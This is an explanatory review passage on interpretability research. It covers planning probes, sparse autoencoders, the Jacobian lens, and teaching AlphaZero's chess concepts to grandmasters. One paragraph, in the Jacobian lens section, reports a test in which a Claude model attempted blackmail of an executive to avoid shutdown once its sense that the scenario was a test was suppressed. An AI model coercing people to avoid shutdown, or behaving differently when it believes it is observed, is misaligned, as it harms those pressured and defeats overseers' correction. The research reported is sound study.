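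The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, but the network usually chose a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe moves. They edited the activations so that the network responded less to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

This supports their explanation but doesn't fully establish it. In a broader set of puzzles, the network with the same edit also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before, so part of the gain may come from making the network more aggressive on puzzles that reward aggression. The edit also made the network fail 129 puzzles it had previously solved, while letting it solve 519 it had previously failed. Still, a researcher who found the look-ahead circuit and assumed that it determined the move would have made thousands of wrong predictions.

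### Language models

Language models don't have a board whose squares line up with their activations, and a text rarely has one best continuation. Researchers therefore use small tasks in which an early word depends on a later one. A model about to write "accountant", for example, must first write "an" instead of "a".

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation that causes a particular later word or idea and also shapes the text leading up to it. In Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, they found that planning ability increased with size. Models that planned had features for "accountant" that caused them to write "an". In rhyming couplets, models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

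Couplets also show why a probe isn't enough. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found that probes at the end of the first line could predict the coming rhyme in models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with higher accuracy in larger models. But patching the activations there showed that only Gemma-3-27B depended on them. The other models kept drawing on the rhyme word in the first line while writing the second, so a stored plan was largely unnecessary.

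*What's the plan?* (2026) describes a similar contrast between two other models. In Gemma2 9B, a feature for words that rhyme with "night" is also active at the line break before the rhyming line, but the corresponding feature in Llama 3.1 8B isn't. This kind of planning therefore seems to depend on the particular model as well as its size.

Choosing a rhyme in advance is also much simpler than what the Sokoban network does. The couplet experiments show that some models represent a later word and prepare for it, but not that they generate several continuations, predict how each would turn out and pick the best. They also test only planning that a model doesn't write down. A model that sets out its options in text before answering may well be searching, using both that text and its activations.

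## Finding features without a list of concepts

The probes in the chess, Othello and Sokoban studies could find only properties that a researcher had already thought of and labelled. Finding knowledge that people lack requires a method that generates candidate concepts without those labels. Checking what activates each unit in a network sometimes works, as it did for the unit that tracked how favourable an Amazon review was, but most units respond to several unrelated things.

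### More features than dimensions

A common explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network uses overlapping directions to represent more features than a layer has dimensions. A *feature* here is anything the network represents along a direction, whether or not people have a name for it. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) credits the hypothesis to Elhage and colleagues.

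Suppose a layer of a chess network has only two units but has to represent three features: an attack on the queen, a check, and a pawn about to promote. It could use these directions, each of length 1:

- queen: (1, 0)
- check: (−0.6, 0.8)
- pawn: (−0.6, −0.8)

A check of strength 5 gives the activations (−3, 4). Using the three directions as concept vectors gives readings of −3 for the queen, 5 for the check and −1.4 for the pawn. If the next layer sets negative readings to zero, only the check's reading remains. The same is true of the queen and the pawn when either occurs alone. Neither unit corresponds to a single feature, because the first is non-zero for all three and the second for both the check and the pawn.

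The scheme fails when features occur together. If the queen and check features both have strength 5, the activations are (2, 4), and reading either feature gives 2 instead of 5. If the queen feature has strength 6 and the others have strength 5, the activations cancel to (0, 0), the same as if no features were active. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once. The problem is less severe in larger layers, because a space of 512 dimensions can hold far more than 512 directions that barely overlap.

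### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to recover these directions from the activations alone. It learns a large set of directions, called a dictionary, and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them. Its encoder turns the activations **x** into a strength for each feature, and its decoder adds the features back together:

fᵢ = max(0, **e**ᵢ · **x** + cᵢ)

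**x̂** = Σ fᵢ**d**ᵢ + **b**

Here **d**ᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1, and training sets **e**ᵢ, cᵢ, **d**ᵢ and **b**. In the form that *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives, training minimises the average of

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty. The number λ sets the balance between them.

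Suppose an SAE has found the three directions above and uses them in its encoder and decoder. Let **b** be zero, every cᵢ be −1 and λ be 0.1. For the activations (−3, 4), the encoder computes −4, 4 and −2.4, which become strengths of 0, 4 and 0. The decoder multiplies the check direction by 4 and gets (−2.4, 3.2). The squared error is 0.6² + 0.8² = 1 and the penalty is 0.4, so the loss is 1.4. Further training would raise the constant for the check feature, because a strength of 5 would reduce the loss to 0.5.

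The penalty is needed because strengths of 6, 10 and 5 would also rebuild (−3, 4) exactly. Without it, that answer would be as good as a single check of strength 5. The penalty is 2.1 for the three strengths and 0.5 for the single check.

But the penalty also makes strengths too low, an effect known as shrinkage. In this example, the loss is smallest at a strength of 4.95 rather than 5. On a scale where 1 means no shrinkage, Karvonen and colleagues measured about 0.98 for SAEs trained on a chess network and 0.80 for an Othello network. To reduce shrinkage, they replaced each fᵢ in the penalty with fᵢᵖ and lowered p from 1 to 0.2 during training. When p is 0.2, fᵢᵖ is 1.38 for a strength of 5 and 1.58 for a strength of 10, so the penalty depends mostly on how many features are active.

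### From a numbered feature to a label

An SAE produces thousands of unlabelled features. To label one, a researcher or a language model looks at the inputs that activate it most strongly and works out what they share. The label is a hypothesis. To test it, someone who has seen only the label predicts whether the feature will be active on new inputs. The new inputs should include some that fit the label but might not activate the feature. For example, a feature that responds only to pins on the king's side of the board could seem to detect all pins if we saw only its strongest activations.

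One of Karvonen and colleagues' chess features seemed to detect a knight on e2 or e7, an odd pair of squares. It was active for e2 when Black was to move and for e7 when White was. They suggest that it may detect an opponent's knight on the e-file, one square in front of the opponent's back rank, which would explain both squares and why the relevant one depends on whose turn it is.

Even with an accurate label, researchers still have to intervene on the feature to see whether the network uses it.

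### Testing the features on board games

Nobody has a complete list of the features an SAE should find in a language model. Karvonen and colleagues therefore used two networks trained on lists of board-game moves, from which a program can calculate the true state of the board. One was the Othello network of Li and colleagues, and the other had the same design but learned from 16 million human chess games. For each network, they trained more than 500 SAEs, each with 4,096 or 8,192 features, on the 512 activations of the sixth layer.

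They used two scores. *Coverage* takes the best feature for each property of the board and averages their F1 scores. *Reconstruction* combines every feature that is right at least 95% of the time about some property, and measures how much of the board they recover together. Suppose a feature is active exactly when a knight is on f3 and a pawn is on e4, which is true in 20 of the 100 positions with a knight on f3. It gives no false alarms but misses 80 knights, so its F1 score for the knight is only 0.33. Together, several such features could still detect every knight on f3.

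For the pieces on each square, the best sparse autoencoders (SAEs) scored 0.48 for coverage and 0.85 for reconstruction in chess, and 0.52 and 0.95 in Othello. Linear probes scored 0.98 or 0.99. The SAEs' features together therefore represented most of the board, but each fact about the board seldom had its own feature.

Results for other chess properties varied much more. The table gives F1 scores, including those of SAEs trained on a randomly weighted copy of the chess network.

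| Property | Linear probe | Best SAE feature | Best SAE feature, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| En passant (a special pawn capture) is legal | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Player has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Player has both bishops | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Player can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Pin | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

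The SAEs may have scored low on forks and pins because the network doesn't encode these concepts linearly, or at all. Linear probes also did badly on them. The SAEs failed more clearly on being able to give check, because the probe showed that the network contained that information.

The last column shows that a feature can look meaningful even when the network has learned nothing. One feature from a network with random weights detected queens almost as well as the best feature from the trained network. Karvonen and colleagues explain that some properties correlate with the move number or with patterns in the notation, and random weights preserve both. The score of 0.54 for giving check may mean even less, because a feature that was active in every position would score 0.52 if a check were possible in 35% of them.

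However, this doesn't undermine the main result. For the pieces on each square, SAEs on the random chess network scored only 0.11 for coverage and 0.01 for reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues had also left out pieces that were still on their starting squares, because most of those can be predicted from the move number. Including them raised an SAE's reconstruction score from 0.01 to 0.52 on the first layer, where probes find very little about the board.

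Later studies used networks that receive the board itself. *Playing Dumb* (2026) examines Maia-2, which predicts the moves of human players at different skill levels. The study trains SAEs with 16,384 features and checks these against 93 labelled chess concepts. Replacing Maia-2's activations with the SAEs' reconstructions changed its moves and win predictions very little. *Chessformer* (2026) studies Maia-3 using a transcoder, which is like an SAE but predicts a component's output from its input. Maia-3 processes each square separately, so researchers can see which square activated a feature. *Chessformer* annotates the first 20 features from each layer and describes the features as highly interpretable. Their order is arbitrary, so these 20 weren't hand-picked, but the judgement is based on the positions that activated each feature most strongly.

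*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) also describes work by Poupart, who trained sparse autoencoders on Leela to compare features in good and bad lines of play. Schut and colleagues make a similar comparison to find concept vectors in AlphaZero.

### Where sparse autoencoders fall short

The features an SAE finds depend on the size of its dictionary. Suppose any attack on a queen adds 3 to the activations along one direction, and an attack by a rook adds another 4 along a second direction at right angles to the first. Two separate features would have strengths of 3 and 4, for a total of 7. A single feature along the combined direction would reconstruct the same activations with a strength of 5, and so with a smaller penalty. A large dictionary has room for a combined feature for each attacking piece, so the general feature for an attacked queen *splits*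 into several. If the general feature survives, it may stay inactive when the attacker is a rook, because the rook feature has *absorbed* it and already includes the general direction. Someone who relied on the general feature's label would then wrongly conclude that the network does not represent the attack.

Features that detect a pawn and a knight together may have a similar origin. A small dictionary, by contrast, may have to merge ideas that a larger one would separate. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents a method that aims to learn features at several levels at once. It cites earlier work whose title says that SAEs "do not find canonical units of analysis". This matters for extracting concepts because a concept is supposed to be a minimal unit of knowledge, and an SAE's loss doesn't determine where one unit ends and the next begins.

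SAEs also leave part of every activation unexplained. Researchers often measure how much this matters by feeding the rebuilt activations back into the network. If the network's prediction error is normally 1.0, rises to 5.0 when they set the layer to zero, and is 1.2 with the rebuilt activations, the SAE has recovered 95% of the loss. Because setting a whole layer to zero is so destructive, the missing 5% could still include an entire skill. This measure also did not distinguish the SAEs with 4,096 features from those with 8,192, although the larger ones did better on coverage and reconstruction.

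Comparing thousands of features with a list of concepts can also produce false matches. With 16,384 features and 93 concepts, there are about 1.5 million pairs. If each pair had a one in a thousand chance of passing a test by luck, about 1,500 would pass. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* proposes limiting the share of false discoveries with "knockoffs", artificial variables that imitate the features but have no real connection to the outcome.

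When researchers know what they want to detect, a simple probe is usually the better tool. In the chess tests, linear probes matched or beat the SAEs on every property. Neel Nanda, who worked on the linear Othello probes and leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, calls SAEs useful but "somewhat limited and flawed" and links to negative results on practical tasks. His comments appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of expert responses to a newer method.

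Defenders of SAEs can reply that this comparison misses their purpose, because the probes had labels for every property and the SAEs had none. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their list of properties reflects their own preconceptions, so a valuable feature missing from the list would not raise an SAE's score. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) adds that SAEs can separate overlapping features more finely than probes do. These are good reasons not to judge SAEs only by how well they detect known concepts. For the same reasons, the board-game scores can't show whether SAEs succeed at their main purpose, which is to find concepts that nobody has listed.

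### Reading activations as words

Some newer methods describe activations in words. For example, a language model can describe one of its own activation vectors in free text, or researchers can train an autoencoder that has to pass the information through a written description. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, point out that these methods can express relationships between ideas but may invent descriptions that the activations don't support. (Other researchers decompose a network's weights instead of its activations.)

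Gurnee and colleagues, a team at the AI company Anthropic, propose a simpler method called the *Jacobian lens*. At each position in a text, a language model keeps a vector of activations, **h**, which its layers update in turn. Multiplying the final vector by a fixed matrix, W, gives a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The method measures how a small change to **h** at layer ℓ would change the final vectors at the same position and all later ones. It averages the results over positions and over 1,000 samples of text:

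Jℓ = average of ∂**h**_final / ∂**h**ℓ.

Apart from a rescaling step, W Jℓ **h**ℓ gives each token a score for how strongly the activations tend to make the model say it, now or later. Strengthening the model's representation of France might make "Paris" more likely in a question about capitals and "French" more likely in a question about languages. Averaging over many texts reduces these context-specific effects and leaves a general tendency to say "France".

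The main evidence comes from reasoning steps that a model doesn't write down. When Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, completes a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appears in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" vectors and left the other activations unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, similar swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

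The "spider" vector might contain some of the "8" vector, in which case the swap would change the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues argue against this, noting that swapping the intermediate idea takes effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer.

They also fitted ordinary probes for the intermediate ideas and split each probe's direction into a combination of up to 25 of their word vectors and a remainder. The word part typically accounted for only 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28%, and in 6% when they stopped the remainder from affecting the word vectors in later layers. Most of a probe's direction may therefore play little part in this kind of reasoning, even if the probe detects the right concept.

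The same selectivity limits what the lens can find. When Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, replacing the vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French" made it identify the passage as French and name Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as an author in that language. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues call such processing automatic. Their word vectors never account for more than 10% of the variance in a layer's activations. They compare these vectors to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes information available throughout the brain, but the results don't depend on that comparison.

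Nanda and two collaborators tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, using 25 samples of text. They reproduced several results, including those on questions in other languages, though swaps had only a weak effect on what the model said it was thinking of. The arithmetic and poetry tests failed, perhaps because of mistakes or because the model was less capable. On two-step questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate idea. We would expect this if the "France" vector already contained some of "Paris", and Nanda suspects his questions were too easy to rule that out. He still finds Anthropic's evidence for the main claim convincing.

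Nanda regards the lens and SAEs as comparable for practical work. The lens takes less compute and has fewer settings to choose, while SAEs should find more of the important concepts along with many more unimportant ones. He expects the lens to be better at suggesting explanations than at confirming them.

One of Anthropic's tests shows why confirmation is difficult. In a scenario where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid shutdown, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens. After Anthropic removed the directions for these words, the model wrote that it was being tested 3% of the time, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 trials, up from 0. The edit may have removed the model's suspicion that the scenario was a test, but Nanda points out that it could also have worked by making those words harder to write, since what a model writes affects what it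 does next.

The Jacobian lens needs no labelled examples, but it uses the model's vocabulary as its list of concepts. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that an idea without a single-token name may appear only as scattered related words, or not at all, and they propose an extension to longer phrases. Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese tokens that mean roughly "what does this mean", and Nanda's team found these active on ambiguous sentences. If a model without such tokens represented the same idea, the lens might not be able to name it.

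This is a serious limitation for anyone looking for machine-unique knowledge, which may have no name in any language. AlphaZero doesn't produce words, so the same calculation applied to its network would rank moves, and people would have to work out what idea connected them.

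## Finding new chess concepts in AlphaZero and teaching them to grandmasters

AlphaZero can't explain its concepts in words, so Schut and colleagues teach them by example instead of translating them. They look for a vector that separates the lines of play AlphaZero chose from those it rejected, collect other positions in which AlphaZero's choice also scores higher along that vector, and let a strong player infer the concept from those positions. McGrath and colleagues had mainly studied concepts people already knew, though they also searched the activations for patterns without predefined labels.

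### From a choice of move to a concept vector

Schut and colleagues start by looking for difficult positions. They take two versions of AlphaZero that differ by 75 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, so the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker. They keep the positions from AlphaZero's games in which the two versions prefer different moves, because any difference between them must come from what AlphaZero learned late in training.

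For each position, AlphaZero's search produces a chosen line of play and many rejected ones. Let **z**ₜ⁺ be a layer's activations after t moves of the chosen line, and **z**ₜ⁻ the activations after t moves of a rejected line. The concept vector **v** is the solution to this problem:

minimise ‖**v**‖₁ such that **v** · **z**ₜ⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**ₜ⁻ for every t up to T.

Here ‖**v**‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries, and minimising it tends to leave most of them at zero. The conditions require the chosen line to contain at least as much of the concept as the rejected line at every step. A vector of zeros would satisfy them, so to get a useful answer, the chosen line must contain more of the concept by some margin.

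Suppose a layer has three activations and the lines last two steps. The chosen line gives (3, 1, 0) and then (4, 0, 3), while the rejected line gives (1, 0, 1) and then (2, 1, 0). The differences are (2, 1, −1) and (2, −1, 3). The vector (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) meets a margin of 1 at both steps, and its entries add up to 1. The vector (0.5, 0, 0) also meets the margin, but its entries add up to only 0.5, so the method picks it. The concept is then "more of the first activation".

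AlphaZero might instead choose a line because it *avoids* something, such as losing a piece, and for those cases Schut and colleagues reverse the inequality. They discard a pair of lines if the two have similar values and the search visited them about equally often, because the choice between them may have been arbitrary. They also add rejected lines that branch off after the first or second move of the chosen line, so that the vector has to fit several of AlphaZero's decisions and not just the first.

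Even so, some vector nearly always meets the conditions, because a line ten moves deep gives at most a few dozen of them and the layer has 16,384 activations. Schut and colleagues accept that many of their vectors represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position. Each vector is therefore only a candidate concept, and most of the evidence for it has to come from later tests.

The first requirement is that the vector also works in other positions. The researchers run AlphaZero's search on more positions and keep those in which the chosen line again scores above a rejected one at every step, which they call *prototypes* of the concept. In one prototype, White's queen and rooks are lined up against a weakened king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to c1 and slowly regroups its pieces on the other side of the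 board. This relieves the pressure on Black's king and gives Black time to respond, but according to AlphaZero it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

### What a difference in rank can show

To decide which layers to search, Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through the network. For each layer, they calculated the *rank* of the activations, which is the number of independent directions needed to reproduce them all.

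| | Input | Layer 19 | Layer 20 | Layer 21 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 730 | 7,857 | 64 | 86 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 64 | 88 | 6,771 |
| Maximum | 7,616 | 16,384 | 64 | 256 | 16,384 |

Schut and colleagues chose layers 19 and 23, where AlphaZero's games have the higher rank by about 5% and 3%. At the input, AlphaZero's games have a slightly lower rank, which they take as evidence that the extra directions don't come merely from more varied positions.

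They informally describe rank as a proxy for the number of concepts, but it is a weak proxy. A robot's heading is one quantity but needs two dimensions, while superposition can fit three features into two dimensions. Rank also counts a direction the same whether positions vary along it enormously or hardly at all. And a higher total doesn't mean that AlphaZero's games contain everything in the human games plus 412 extra directions, because each set could have thousands of directions that the other lacks. The table is a reasonable guide to where to look, but it can't establish that AlphaZero has learned anything people haven't.

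### Teaching a weaker network first

A concept should help whoever learns it, so Schut and colleagues tested each candidate on a student, an earlier copy of AlphaZero saved during training, before they involved any people. The student had to have learned chess but not the concept, so they chose the latest copy whose preferred move matched AlphaZero's in fewer than 20% of the concept's test positions.

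They divide the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set. The student's weights then change to reduce

Σ KL(πₜ(x), πₛ(x)),

where the sum runs over the training positions x, πₜ and πₛ are the move probabilities of the teacher and the student, and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Finally, they count how often the student and the teacher prefer the same move in the test positions.

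After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, student networks matched AlphaZero's choices as often as a network that had trained on self-play for 10,000 to 250,000 steps. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, also labelled with the teacher's moves, improved much less.

In that comparison, the students trained on prototypes also did better on *random* positions than the students trained on random positions. The prototypes may therefore have been better training data in general, perhaps because they are harder or more decisive positions, and this could account for some of the gain on the concept's own test set. Training a student on the prototypes of a different concept would be a stricter comparison, since those would be just as instructive but about something else.

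This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues attribute this to the rule for choosing a student, which requires the student to begin with less than 20% agreement. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how many of AlphaZero's concepts can be taught.

### Measuring novelty

The second filter compares how well each concept vector can be rebuilt from the activations of the two sets of games. Schut and colleagues calculate a series of perpendicular directions for each set, take the first k, and find the combination that comes closest to **v**. The novelty score is

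(error using k human directions) − (error using k AlphaZero directions),

with both errors squared. If **v** is (0.6, 0.8), the first human direction is (1, 0) and the first AlphaZero direction is (0, 1), the errors are 0.64 and 0.36 and the score is 0.28. They accept a concept only if its score is positive for every k they try. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had survived the first filter, so of every 10,000 original candidates about 175 remained.

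The score does not depend on anyone's opinion of what counts as a new idea in chess. But it measures which positions arise in games, not what players know. The activations for the human games come from AlphaZero's network, so if a grandmaster overlooked a brilliant regrouping, the activations for that position could still contain the idea, which would then wrongly appear to be known to humans. An idea that every grandmaster knows but rarely gets to play could look new. The candidates also came from AlphaZero's own games, which gives its directions an advantage.

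Neither filter tests whether AlphaZero uses the vector when it picks a move. In the 2023 preprint, Schut and colleagues tried *amplification*, which means strengthening a concept in the activations to see how play changes, much as the Othello researchers edited discs. They ran this test on puzzles with themes that people had already labelled, not on the new concepts, so it can only help show whether the method finds usable vectors for familiar ideas.

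### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each studied three or four concepts, different for each player. The study had three phases.

1. The grandmaster tried to find the best continuation in four puzzles per concept.
2. The grandmaster saw the same puzzles again, this time with the lines AlphaZero preferred.
3. The grandmaster tried four new puzzles per concept.

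Schut and colleagues randomly assigned the puzzles to the first or third phase, and did not tell the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. The players wrote down their reasoning. According to the preprint, a correct move counted as wrong if the reasoning behind it was wrong.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
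| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

Together the players went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24 out of 51. (The published table gives the fourth player's gain as 6 percentage points, which would fit a score of 7 out of 16, or 44%.) Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

All four players improved, but this could have happened by luck as often as one time in 16. If the second phase had taught them nothing, each would still have had up to an even chance of doing better the second time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call this statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because eight rises, three ties and two falls with a net gain of 11 puzzles would give a standard error of at least about 0.3. Ignoring the ties,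 if rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time.

The results are some evidence of a real improvement. The sample was small because there are very few world champions and each puzzle took them a long time. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary and the result a proof of concept.

### A concept that one player seemed to learn

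The published paper describes one concept in detail. A grandmaster solved none of that concept's four puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's lines and solved two afterwards.

In one of the early puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, provoking Black to attack it by moving a pawn to h6, and only then retreats it to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the pawn's advance has weakened the shelter around Black's king. A few moves later White gives up the queen, conventionally worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together, and continues developing the other pieces. This sacrifice leaves White better off with Black's pawn on h6, but would lose the game without that pawn move.

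In another puzzle, AlphaZero plays a quiet queen move to d2, partly to prepare a pawn sacrifice on b4. The pawn advance removes some of the cover for White's king on b1, but it gains space and opens the position at a bad time for Black. The grandmaster missed this too and, after seeing the line, called the queen move useful but the plan "not natural".

Schut and colleagues say the puzzles share a quiet move that improves a piece and prepares an unconventional long-term sacrifice. They admit that it isn't obvious why these examples should form one distinct concept. To investigate further, they built a graph relating the new vector to vectors for known concepts. The graph linked the new concept to an increase in White's space and to recapturing pieces, which fits both puzzles but would also fit much of ordinary chess.

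Four puzzles are also a very small sample. A player with a one in four chance of solving any puzzle, which was the average before teaching, would score none out of four and then at least two out of four about 8% of the time without learning anything. With 13 concepts in the study, we should expect roughly one such case by luck. The example illustrates AlphaZero's ideas well, but on its own it isn't evidence that anyone learned one.

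### Concepts with no gain, and what "correct" means

Five of the 13 concepts brought no improvement. A player might fail because humans can't understand the concept, or because four examples aren't enough to teach it. Schut and colleagues also mention that some puzzles may have been harder than others, and that players may have overthought them. With only four puzzles before and four after, one unusually hard puzzle could turn a gain into a tie.

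The definition of a correct answer is also a problem. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, and in the preprint Schut and colleagues didn't restrict the puzzles to positions with one clearly best move. They also record cases in which a grandmaster objected to AlphaZero's solution. If two moves are tied for best and AlphaZero picks the first, a grandmaster who plays the second loses a point for an equally good move. If the grandmaster learns in the second phase which moves AlphaZero tends to choose, and later picks the first of two such moves, the score rises although the play is no better.

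How often grandmasters match AlphaZero's move therefore measures how well they predict AlphaZero. This is a legitimate test of whether people understand the system, and it may be more important than a test of chess knowledge for someone who has to supervise a machine. But it doesn't show that the grandmasters know more about chess than before. To show that, researchers would need positions with a clear best move, or results from games that begin in positions where the concept applies.

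### Other reasons why the scores might rise

The study had no control group. Each grandmaster's first score served as the baseline, so anything that changed between the first and third phases could have produced the gain, including practice with unusually difficult puzzles.

Schut and colleagues discuss one such possibility, that seeing AlphaZero's answers encouraged the players to look for complex and counterintuitive moves in general. They reply that world-class players should be harder to influence this way because they already look for such moves routinely. That is plausible, but the players' first scores make it less reassuring. A player who misses three puzzles out of four by choosing natural moves could improve a lot just by distrusting natural moves in this test, and even champions may start doing so after AlphaZero has surprised them a dozen times.

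The experiment with student networks was better designed, because some of the networks studied random positions. The grandmaster study could have included a similar control group, which would have seen AlphaZero's lines for positions unrelated to the concepts and then taken the same final test. If both groups improved equally, the players would have learned something general about AlphaZero's style rather than the specific concepts.

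Such an experiment would need to be much larger. Suppose general familiarity with AlphaZero would raise scores to 35% and learning the concepts would raise them to 47%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 260 final puzzles in each group, even if every puzzle counted as independent evidence. At 12 puzzles per player, each group would need about 22 players, which is more than there are living world champions. Schut and colleagues also want a larger study, but they chose champions because they expected that only players at the edge of human knowledge could learn what lies beyond it. Weaker players might need to be taught with something other than bare examples.

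It is also unclear how new the concepts were to these players. They had already found AlphaZero's move in a quarter of the puzzles, though perhaps by calculation, without grasping a general idea. Their comments suggest novelty, since they called some moves "something new" and said one idea was hard to spot even after they had seen it. Schut and colleagues think AlphaZero combines known elements of chess in ways that break human rules of thumb, because players learn early which ideas belong to which kinds of position and AlphaZero never acquired those habits. They don't argue that it has discovered wholly unfamiliar elements. AlphaZero gives less weight to material than people do and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. They also note that its purpose is to play the best move, while people try to beat a particular opponent, who may be tired or short of time.

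These results are hard to check because nobody has stated the concepts in words. If a concept came with a rule, other players could apply it to new positions and critics could look for exceptions. With only a handful of examples, two grandmasters could learn different ideas, both improve, and never find out that they disagreed. Schut and colleagues defend using examples without explanations by arguing that generated explanations can also fail, and that describing a new idea in existing words would make it resemble an old one.

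### Explanations that a program can score

In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) start by asking a language model to explain why the engine Stockfish prefers one move to another. They require each explanation to be a *motif*, a short program that returns true or false for any position. They can then test whether the motif holds in positions the model hasn't seen.

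For each of 100 positions from master games, they generate three groups of later positions. *Positives* come after Stockfish's best move and keep its advantage. *Negatives* come after a weaker first move. *Nearby negatives* come after the best move and a later mistake that loses the advantage. The language model is given four positives and four negatives. Its motif then has to return true on eight new positives, and false on eight new negatives and eight nearby negatives. The score is the lowest of the three accuracies.

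The nearby negatives catch explanations that rely on an incidental feature of the position. In one example, the motif "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the positives from the negatives perfectly. But the pawn was still on d6 after White had blundered the advantage away, so it can't have been the reason for the advantage.

When Press and Golubev asked language models for general chess ideas, most of the motifs were brittle in this way. Their alternative, BinProp, builds a stock of motifs beforehand. A language model proposes 100 motifs one at a time, and a program tests each on 100,000 winning positions and 100,000 losing ones. Being ahead in material, for example, holds in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. BinProp keeps a motif if these two percentages differ by more than one point and the motif doesn't overlap too much with a better one. To explain a particular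 move, it picks motifs that have a large gap in general and also fit the examples at hand. The table gives average scores for the best three models and two others.

| Language model | Asked directly | With BinProp |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.031 | 0.296 |
| Opus 5 | 0.049 | 0.291 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.085 | 0.254 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.173 | 0.214 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.102 | 0.174 |

BinProp improved the scores of all eight models tested in both chess and Go, and the best Go score rose from 0.245 to 0.314. An earlier method, which wrote commentary from concept probes on Leela, scored only 0.051 in chess with Fable 5.

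The scores are still low. Tossing a coin for every position would average about 0.35, more than any model achieved with BinProp. The coin scores well because the scoring heavily penalises consistent mistakes. A motif that is right about every positive and every negative but wrong about every nearby negative scores zero, whereas a coin is rarely wrong about all eight positions in a group. So BinProp's motifs aren't worse than random, but a score of 0.3 is still far too low for a reliable explanation, and average scores are hard to interpret without a baseline for chance.

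Press and Golubev also showed pairs of explanations to 15 titled chess masters, who chose BinProp's explanation over the direct answer 59.9% of the time. The 95% confidence interval is 48.5% to 70.9%, so the masters may have had no preference. The preference was stronger on questions where the masters agreed with one another. Sets of motifs with higher scores also matched Stockfish's choice between two continuations more often, but some of this match is expected because Stockfish's evaluations also define the score.

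This approach addresses two weaknesses of the grandmaster study, since every idea is written down and tested on cases chosen to expose its flaws. But it doesn't search for knowledge unique to machines. Press and Golubev never look at an engine's activations, and they state that their score doesn't measure whether a motif matches the engine's reasoning. The ideas come from language models trained on human writing, and most are familiar, such as extra material, a pair of bishops or a dangerous passed pawn. The masters only judged which explanation was better and didn't have to apply the explanations to new positions.

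### Teaching in conversation

Schut and colleagues suggest that players might learn more if they could try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it replies. A grandmaster who preferred to attack with the rook could then find out what goes wrong.

Kim and colleagues go further and imagine a version of AlphaZero built on a language model, which would question a player to find out what she already understands. If she were comfortable with sacrifices but lost in slow positional play, the model would set puzzles at the edge of her ability, give the unfamiliar concept a name and explain it in stages. She could interrupt with questions. They describe this as the player and the model each building up a picture of the other. No experiment has tested the proposal yet.

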